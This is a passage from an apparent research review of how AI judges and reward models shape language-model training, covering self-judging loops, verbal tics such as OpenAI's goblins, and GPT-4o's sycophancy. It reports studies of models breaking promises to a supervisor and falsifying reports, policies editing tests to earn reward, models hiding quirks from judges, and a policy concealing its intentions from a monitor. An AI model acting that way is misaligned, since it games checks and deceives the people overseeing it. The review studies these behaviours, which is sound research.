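Calibration error is the gap between the judge's scores and the share of answers that were correct, averaged over ten score ranges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the correct value, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both measures.

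Training on the answer key itself raised the policy's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.9%, so the judge with the added layer worked about as well as the key. Random rewards raised accuracy only to 72.8%. The difference between the policies trained with the two judges is within the margin of error.

If the policy had learned to exploit a judge, that judge's scores should have risen above the true accuracy. Neither judge's scores did, so the experiment doesn't show that the added layer prevented exploitation. The conditions also made exploitation less likely, since the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy and the training was short. In Wang and colleagues' runs, only two of the planted quirks had taken hold by step 100. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the judge.

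The judge was less reliable on problems that the starting model mostly failed. When a policy was trained on these problems alone, the judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% on new problems, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained with the answer key.

A well-calibrated judge can still have a quirk. Suppose 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right, but the rate is 90% for hesitant answers and 70% for confident ones. The judge is perfectly calibrated at that score, yet a policy could raise its reward by sounding more confident.

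### When the model has beliefs about its judge

In the experiments so far, a feature spreads because answers that have it score well. A language model can also learn about its judge from documents or from clues in a task, and change its answers accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the judge rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request after data attached to the task showed that a grader rewarded even ones.

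Simply telling a model what its grader likes is a poor test, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues changed the belief through training instead:

1. They chose a harmless matter of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of documents according to which the grader prefers one style and another party, such as users, prefers the other. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't just imitate them.
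3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles they used.

The other party is needed because a helpful model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses a style that its documents say the grader prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses it when its documents say the grader dislikes it, the measure is

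$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader more than the other party. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It was less reliable for the user-pleasing model on three other tests.

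They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The preference for following the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The measure changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other. The training therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, though the rise was small or uncertain on some of the tests.

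#### The promise test

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. Each figure in the table is based on about 300 trials.

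| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Results were similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

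These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

#### Spread to choices that training never rewarded

The same method gives some evidence that a rewarded habit can affect unrelated choices. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to earn rewards by editing the tests that checked their code. Højmark and colleagues measured how much these models followed the grader on a choice between two ways of building a list in Python. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

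The documents didn't mention editing tests, and editing tests has nothing to do with how to build a list. The models had apparently learned something more general than a particular trick, though Kimi learned it much less strongly.

#### How a belief differs from a tail

A reward-seeking model can change its behaviour as soon as its belief about the judge changes, without any selection on the new behaviour. A peacock's tail, by contrast, stays the same length if peahens' tastes change, and shorter tails become common only over generations, as the males that have them leave more offspring.

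A built-in quirk should show up in tests much as it does in use, as long as the prompts are similar. If a quirk depends on what the model believes about the judge, the model may hide it whenever it thinks the judge disapproves, so a clean test result is weaker evidence that the quirk is absent. Correcting the judge won't remove a built-in quirk without further training, but a reward-seeking model might drop the quirk once it learns of the correction, then resume it where it believes a different judge is scoring its output.

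Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such a model might pursue something other than reward, such as having each of its actions reinforced, or being deployed whether or not it gets a high reward. A model that wants to be deployed could try to please whoever decides whether to release it, even if that person's tastes had no influence on its training.

A model's beliefs about its judge also limit what the covariance theorem can predict from the judge's scores. The copies in the o3 experiment adopted a coding style after reading that a grader liked it, although no judge had rewarded them for that style during the document training. To predict such a change, researchers would need to know both what the judge prefers and what the model believes about the judge.

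## Training experiments in which the judge also changes

When developers retrain a judge on a model's latest outputs, the new labels can correct or strengthen the judge's quirks. An outside labeller keeps supplying new labels in the first experiments below, while the judge in the last ones learns only from the model or from itself.

### A judge that learns a quirk from the model

*Alignment Tampering* studies one full round of a loop in which a policy's outputs shape a new judge and the judge then trains the policy. The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were accurate and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest avoided the word and gave harmful advice. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on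 the best and worst answers to each prompt.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the winning answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the losing answer did. Human labellers produced nearly the same imbalance (36% and 1.3%). The labels showed which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality. In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. Training the policy against this reward model raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

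To check that the correlation was responsible, the researchers built two more policies and applied best-of-16 selection, which had raised the original policy's share of answers with "AI" from 20% to 60%. In one, answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, and the share rose from 11% to 33%. In the other, the two kinds were about equally good, and the share didn't rise.

The new judge accounts for only part of the jump from 19% to nearly 100%. The audits showed that even a judge that disliked the word "AI" could favour this policy's answers that contained it. A better test used the same comparisons to train judges for two ordinary models, which had no such correlation between the word and the answers a judge favoured. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. The judges' learned preference for the word therefore did affect the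 models, but much less than the original jump suggests.

This resembles the start of Fisher's argument, where a preference spreads because the trait accompanies something useful. A runaway would also require the preference to keep growing, and the researchers' five-round version of the experiment suggests it didn't. In each round, GPT-4.1 labelled the latest policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts, a new judge learned from all the data so far, and the policy's training restarted from its original weights. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth.

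The researchers' explanation is that nearly every new answer contained "AI" by then, so most new pairs gave the judge no information about the word and could neither correct nor reinforce the quirk. Dilution may not fully explain the result, though, because the one-sided pairs from the first round would still have made up about 14% of the data in the fifth, and in a separate test 5% was enough for best-of-N selection to spread the word. The fifth judge also improved quality more slowly, because good answers and the keyword occurred together in this policy's output.

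### Four rounds with a fixed labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop without planting a quirk. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their judges had 70 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the large model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new judge and then a policy against it. The judge's weights changed between rounds, but every judge started from the same checkpoint, so earlier judges could influence later ones only through the training data.

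Overoptimisation fell from round to round. The judge's scores moved closer to the labeller's, and the policy earned higher scores from the labeller at the same KL divergence from its starting point. In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 dropped below zero on the labeller's scale, but by the fourth round they stayed above zero at that distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap between the judge's and the labeller's scores remained.

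Two design choices affected the result:

- **Which data the judge sees.** Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave up some quality. Pooling also gives the judge more data, which probably accounts for much of its advantage. Averaging the judges from different rounds didn't help much at 70 million parameters, but combining their scores came close to pooling when the judges had 160 million.
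- **Where the policy starts.** Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second, and in the third and fourth their average score from the labeller never rose above zero. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. As the covariance theorem implies, a better judge can't improve a policy whose answers hardly differ.

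These results are evidence against runaway under these conditions, because runaway would have widened the gap between judge and labeller in each round. The policies that failed to recover don't fit the runaway pattern either, since they stayed stuck while new judges were learning from fresh labels.

The labeller never changed, however. In practice, human raters' tastes may shift, and developers might replace an AI labeller with a newer model that learned from similar outputs. The experiment also counts any quirk of the labeller as quality, and it measures overall error, so a single quirk could have grown while the average improved. A policy this small may miss exploits that a current model would find.

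### Observed outcomes and revised criteria

Researchers can also anchor a judge to success or failure at a physical task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robot-arm experiment in which researchers used the robot's own attempts to refit a model that estimates the probability of success. After two rounds, success rose from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another, 8 to 12 points more than with a fixed reward model. The survey warns that repeated revision without an independent reference can amplify a mistake in the reward. One safeguard it describes is to check before training that a new reward function ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.

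A judge can also change while its weights stay the same. *HarnessRL* (2026) revises the written criteria that a judge applies, for instance by giving less weight to a task once all the answers meet its criteria, or by replacing a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. In one run on a chemistry task, the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The judge had become stricter, which is closer to the resistance in chase-away selection than to Fisher's process. The system also compares old and new criteria on the same recorded answers, so it can separate a change in the judge from a change in the policy. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show whether it can still distinguish between the current policy's answers.

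*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a different way of handling an exploit, in a model that predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. The model can raise its score by inserting self-praise into its predictions, which exploits a weakness the judge already had. In response, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which self-praise can't affect, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

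### Policies that reward themselves

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies mathematics training with no outside labels. In its main examples, the policy earns more for answers that agree with its others, as in Ding's majority-vote model. The rule is fixed, but its verdicts change whenever the policy does. The paper measures three things:

- **Noise** is the average difference between the reward an answer received and the reward it would have received from the answer key.
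- **Coupling** is one minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward implied by the policy's own answers. A value of 1 means that the policy alone determines its reward.
- **Skew** shows whether the errors reward wrong answers more than random errors would at the same accuracy.

Suppose 10 of 16 answers share one mistake, four are right, and two share another mistake. A majority vote gives full reward to the ten and none to the four correct answers, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.88. Rewarding each answer by the share of answers that agree with it lowers the noise to 0.59. If 12 answers had shared one mistake and four had been right, every reward from the majority vote would have been wrong.

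The researchers then trained a small model on arithmetic, adding chosen kinds of error to correct rewards. More noise slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. Coupling reinforced the answers the policy already favored, so it helped on problems where the majority answer was right and did harm on the rest.

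The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, averaged over six sets of test problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The policy judging its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
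| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two policies voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The last row shows the paper's remedy, in which two policies each supply half of the answers and the reward depends on their pooled vote. The method gives the vote less weight when agreement is weak, and it merges the two policies into one at the end. It kept coupling high on correct answers and lowered it on wrong ones. The paper reports a 6.2% advantage over the best earlier method, which is a difference of 2.2 percentage points.

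All the methods without an answer key left the model solving fewer problems in eight tries than before training, apparently because it had settled on one wrong answer to some problems it used to solve occasionally.

The feedback is positive because an answer earns more reward as it becomes more common, but it favours individual answers and stops once the policy is certain. Under majority voting, it raised average accuracy. The worst collapse came when the policy judged its answers explicitly, although those rewards were less coupled overall than majority votes. The measures also track rewards on the policy's current answers, so they can't show whether its standards changed or only its writing did. The collapse may have been a runaway, but these experiments don't demonstrate that.

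### A higher pass rate with the same accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge's weights changed during training. But Zhou also gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, and on a smaller test set its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%. The frozen copy did about as badly as the judge that changed, so the experiment shows a policy exploiting a weakness that the original judge already had.

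Other results support this reading. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. Over five rounds of self-judging, the pass rate levelled off near 90%. In a separate test on programming problems, letting a judge pick the best of 16 programs widened the gap from 20 points to 59 without any training.

Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers:

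| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Training directly against the three-judge panel made things worse, raising the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%.

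Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so at 20% accuracy the gap could be at most 80 points, and it reached 74. When the model could reason, it was usually right, and the gap was only about 9 to 12 points. The effect also varied between runs. With Gemma as both policy and judge, pass rates rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

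The most effective correction was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. Training with rewards from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer prevented the inflation. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem (Zhou's was right 93% of the time) and answers that a program can match exactly. On the programming problems, writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable.

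This may also explain why pooling helped in one study and failed in the other. The two policies in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* each solved the problem before voting, whereas Zhou's judges all looked at the same persuasive answer.

### A preference that moves with the model

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. Imitation alone rarely strengthened a trait. It did so in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. In one chat setting, the trait grew when the experiment started with 24 examples but declined when it started with 26.

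Preference training had a stronger effect. This experiment used a fixed rule instead of a learned judge. The rule always preferred the latest model's answer to the original model's, to represent users who like whatever the newest model does. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from the last, but the growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model.

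A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests why. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi_{j-1}$ the latest one. The Bradley-Terry reward that fits these comparisons is $\log(\pi_{j-1}/\pi_0)$, so the reward for a trait increases with how much the latest model overuses it. Suppose the models differ only in that trait. Let $\ell_j$ be how far its log-odds have moved from the original, and let $\eta$ be the strength of one generation's training. Then

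$$\text{continuing: } \ell_j = (1+\eta)\,\ell_{j-1}, \qquad \text{restarting: } \ell_j = \eta\,\ell_{j-1}$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and an initial shift of 1, continuing gives shifts of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, while restarting gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13. If $\eta$ were above 1, the trait would grow even with restarts. A trait grew in only one restarting set-up, which used a large dataset and a constant learning rate. Both should raise $\eta$, but the growth stopped after the second generation.

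In this experiment, the reward for a trait rises as the trait spreads, which is the feedback a runaway requires. But Roe and colleagues built that feedback into the rule, so the result can't show that real users' tastes would change with a model's output in this way. Their scores for each trait run from 1 to 100 and level off near the top, which makes it hard to tell whether the underlying growth accelerated. The growth also made sentences short and repetitive.

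### Judges that help to write their own labels

Some recent methods update the judge and policy together without outside labels, and their papers report stable gains. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter reward model scores the policy's latest answers and predicts the average score for each prompt. Answers that score well above the prediction become positive examples, and answers that score well below it become negative ones. The judge therefore labels its own training data, and its weights change at every step.

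The judge's average accuracy on six tests of reward models rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, it rose from 80.0% to 82.3%, so the judge doesn't seem to have become more dependent on style. With the policy frozen, the average reached only 76.5%, which suggests that answers from a policy that is still training help the judge a little. A new policy trained against the finished judge also did slightly better on two tests than the one trained alongside the judge.

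The stability depends on details of the method. When the researchers replaced the learned prediction with the average score of the sampled answers, the judge's accuracy fell to about 69%. The update also has no check for whether the policy has fooled the judge, so if the judge scores a bad answer far too highly, that answer becomes a positive example. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the policy as searching for the judge's weaknesses, but finding a weakness doesn't correct it unless the labels contain information that the judge lacks.

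*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge on pairs of answers labeled by how they were made, so the labels don't depend on the judge's own scores. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. The judge is trained to prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks to one written in a single attempt. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while two comparison methods that didn't update the judge got worse after two.

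Those labels could still carry a quirk, because an answer assembled from several parts is probably longer than one written in a single attempt. If the judge learned to reward length, the Solver would write longer answers, and the assembled ones might become longer still. The labels would then always favour answers longer than the Solver's current ones, and an open-ended preference like this allows runaway. The reported gains make a severe version unlikely, but tracking answer length and the judge's preference for it over the ten rounds would test this directly.

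*RLAnything* (2026) trains the judge by rewarding verdicts that agree with an estimate of each step's quality. The paper proves that this makes the judge better at predicting outcomes, so the estimate serves as the anchor. Meta-Rewarding, which *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, uses less outside information after initial training on human rankings. One model then writes answers, judges them and judges its own judgments. This arrangement is the most like inheriting trait and preference together, yet its improvements slowed in later rounds. Its designers also added a rule that favours the shorter answer when scores are close, so the results don't show how length would change without it.

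### Do judge and policy settle on shared blind spots?

The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites two studies for its claim that judge and policy often converge on shared shortcuts. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the judge's errors shrank. The other study shows a policy learning to hide its intentions from a monitor, but it does not show the monitor adapting to the policy.

Zhou's results fit the claim better, since judges from three model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. But the judges shared that weakness before training began, and the policy only learned to exploit it. The experiment by Roe and colleagues is the only one here in which the reward for a trait clearly rises as the trait spreads, and the researchers imposed that rule themselves. To find out whether a learned judge can also come to reward a trait more as it spreads, researchers would have to test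 successive judges on matched pairs over many rounds, with labels from raters or models whose preferences can change.

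## Habits of deployed models and the tastes of their users

Companies repeatedly retrain their deployed models, often on text that earlier models wrote, and revise their judges as they go. If runaway happens in AI training, deployed models are a likely place to find it. But companies seldom publish what they rewarded, so most reports of odd habits describe only the outputs. OpenAI has given unusually full accounts of two habits, the goblins and a period of flattery in 2025.

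### The goblins

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had risen 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its mentions of gremlins had risen 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time. The company investigated again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

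The second investigation led investigators to the "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate without it. The personality's instructions explain part of this, since they told the model to be playful, undercut pretension and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out, tending to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

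This comparison is a good test of whether the word will spread, since a fixed judge amplifies whatever accompanies high scores, as Shapira and colleagues proved. It is a weaker test of which feature raised the scores, because the answers with goblins may also have been the most playful, and a reward for playfulness would favour them even if the word itself had no effect. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by scoring each answer twice, once as written and once with an ordinary word in place of the creature. Its account doesn't mention such a test, the size of the score difference, or whether the reward came from human raters, a reward model or an AI judge with written instructions.

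#### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

When a rare word becomes more frequent by the same proportion in two sets of responses, its log-odds rise by about the same amount in both. If mentions went from 2% to 4% of Nerdy responses and from 0.02% to 0.04% of the others, for example, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7 in each. So the training seems to have made creature words more probable by a similar factor whatever the instructions, and to have done little to widen the relative gap between Nerdy responses and the rest. That gap led OpenAI to the right reward, but it probably comes more from the personality's instructions, or from earlier training, than from the reward's effect in the run that OpenAI tracked.

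The habit could also pass from one model to the next through training data, because developers often fine-tune a new model on responses that an earlier one wrote. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant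 to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been part of its training. GPT-5.5 may therefore not be a pure case of inheritance, in which a habit persists after the reward that selected it is gone. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from old text and how much from the reward.

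#### Was the judge changing too?

In OpenAI's account of the feedback loop, the reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and fine-tuning on those answers makes the next model more inclined to produce it. This loop doesn't change the judge. Each model starts out mentioning goblins more often than the last, and repeated selection by the same judge can make the mentions increase faster and faster for a while. To show a runaway, OpenAI would have needed to find that successive rewards favoured creature words by a widening margin, but its audit gives only one figure, with no breakdown by model generation.

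A newsletter, *chatgpt goblins why openai had to write a restraining order*, puts the increase in mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality at 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This doesn't establish that growth accelerated from the earlier 175%, because that figure covers all of ChatGPT rather than one personality, and the amount of training between releases may also have differed.

These figures also don't show how common the goblins were. An increase of 175% could mean a rise from 1 to 2.75 mentions per 100,000 responses, or from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000. OpenAI also accepts that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so the baseline may already have included some of the effect.

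Users had noticed the goblins before OpenAI explained them. In March 2026, pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* on the forum Hacker News, and a commenter suggested that phrases like "gremlins in the machine" pack a lot of meaning into one word. A model that often explains messy systems might therefore favour them without any special reward. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a reward can only amplify something the model already does occasionally, but it makes the reward's contribution to the habit harder to estimate.

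The evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, had no instruction against creatures in place and said that its traffic confirmed the trend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, describes tests of five GPT models that mostly failed to produce goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in two of 50 answers. The post presents these results as evidence against a training artefact, but a link to OpenAI's explanation was added later.

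These tests were too small and too unlike ordinary use to provide much evidence. A habit that appears in 1% of responses will be absent from ten runs about 90% of the time, and a question that asks for a single word leaves no room for a metaphor. Any quick audit can miss a quirk that is obvious across millions of conversations.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a goblin count for any model after GPT-5.5, so whether the filtering worked is an open question.

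### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Users' stored memories also made the flattery worse in some cases.

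A model can change direction like this even if no individual signal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, flattery loses 0.24 points overall. If they have equal weight, it gains 0.15. The combined score now rewards flattery because the developers changed the weights, and the model's own flattery did not influence that change. This makes it a case of transfer, like the goblins, although the account is OpenAI's early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

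OpenAI's checks failed. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI put the users' response ahead of the experts' concerns when it decided to release the model.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured much the same taste. People who press thumbs-up for flattery will probably also prefer a flattering model in a short trial. The experts were closer to an independent check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That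 would help if people's liking for flattery fades with exposure, but OpenAI gave no data on whether it does.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that helps explain the episode. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to adopt a warmer persona. On consequential tasks, the warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

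### Overused words and other tics

The best-known verbal tic of language models is probably the word "delve". Juzek and Ward searched for similar words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They identified 21, according to Wu and colleagues. Comparisons between models suggested preference training as a plausible cause, but an exploratory study with human participants did not settle the mechanism. The evidence is weaker than in the goblin case, where OpenAI could inspect the reward itself.

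In Anthropic's Claude, a habit and the judge's instructions may influence each other. Users have complained that Claude overuses "genuine" and "genuinely". Those words also appear dozens of times in Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. An AI judge that scores answers against such a document might reward its vocabulary along with its principles. But a Claude model may have written some of the document, in which case the habit would have come first. The influence would run both ways if each new constitution took its wording from the latest model and then served as a standard for the next one, but at present this is only a conjecture from word counts.

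Several 2026 system cards, the reports that companies publish about the testing of new models, discuss graders. OpenAI's alignment blog cites the cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and a preview of GPT-5.6 as reporting that the models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. Such reasoning is different from a stylistic habit that someone has traced to a particular reward.

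Wu and colleagues report a measurement of sycophancy from the card for Claude Opus 5.5. Automated auditors ran about 4,000 investigations per model and scored unprompted flattery, agreement and contrition from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, against 1.77 for Opus 5. The scores suggest a small improvement on Anthropic's own test, but they don't show how often users encounter flattery or which training change was responsible.

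There is even less evidence about most tics in current models. Wu and colleagues checked the offerings of eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements. They propose measuring both the share of responses in which a pattern occurs and the share in which it occurs and a reader judges it unnecessary. Under the second measure, the references to frogs by OpenAI's models would not have counted as a quirk. This measure also avoids treating every repeated phrase as a quirk, since a technical term may be frequent because the subject needs it.

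Telling a model to drop a habit doesn't always work. *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one user's attempt to stop several models from writing dialogue in which each line neatly caps the one before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mostly complied. GPT-5.6 used the device less often but kept producing new variants of it. This is an informal test, but it suggests why a ban on particular words, like the one in Codex, may leave the underlying tendency in place.

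### What raters and users reward

Developers usually rely on human judgment as an external standard, so the raters' own tastes matter. Sharma and colleagues studied five early chatbots and the human preference data used to train such models. Raters often preferred answers that matched the user's stated view, and training a model to earn higher ratings could make it less truthful.

Cheng and colleagues published a larger study of personal advice in *Science* in 2026. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did in comparable responses. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict. They still preferred the validating assistant and trusted it more.

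This is close to a laboratory version of OpenAI's mistake. If developers asked those participants which assistant to release, the participants would choose the one that had worsened their judgment. In the earlier two-variable model, an anchor with this preference would keep the system's flattery at some level above zero.

People don't favour every habit that might make a chatbot seem friendly. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that readers preferred less human-like text in many settings. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people showed no overall preference for flattery. The difference from the results on advice may come from who is judging. Someone whose own conduct is in question has more reason to enjoy agreement than a third party rating an answer to a stranger.

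#### Style in public rankings

Public rankings are a further source of selection, because companies want their models to rank highly. Arena turns its visitors' votes into scores using a Bradley-Terry model. A model that writes longer or more heavily formatted answers can gain votes that have nothing to do with substance, so in 2024 Arena introduced a correction for style. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the equation:

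$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

- $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models.
- $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure a feature of their answers, such as length.
- $\gamma$ is how much that feature attracts votes when the models are equally strong.

If $\gamma$ is zero, style has no effect and the correction changes nothing. In Arena's first analysis, length had a much larger effect than lists, headings or bold type, and some models moved several places in the ranking after the correction.

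The correction doesn't separate useful length from padding. If a longer answer wins because it covers more of the question, the equation still attributes the advantage to style. The corrected ranking is fairer to concise models, but $\gamma$ is an upper estimate of the voters' quirk if extra length often improves answers.

### Do people's tastes change?

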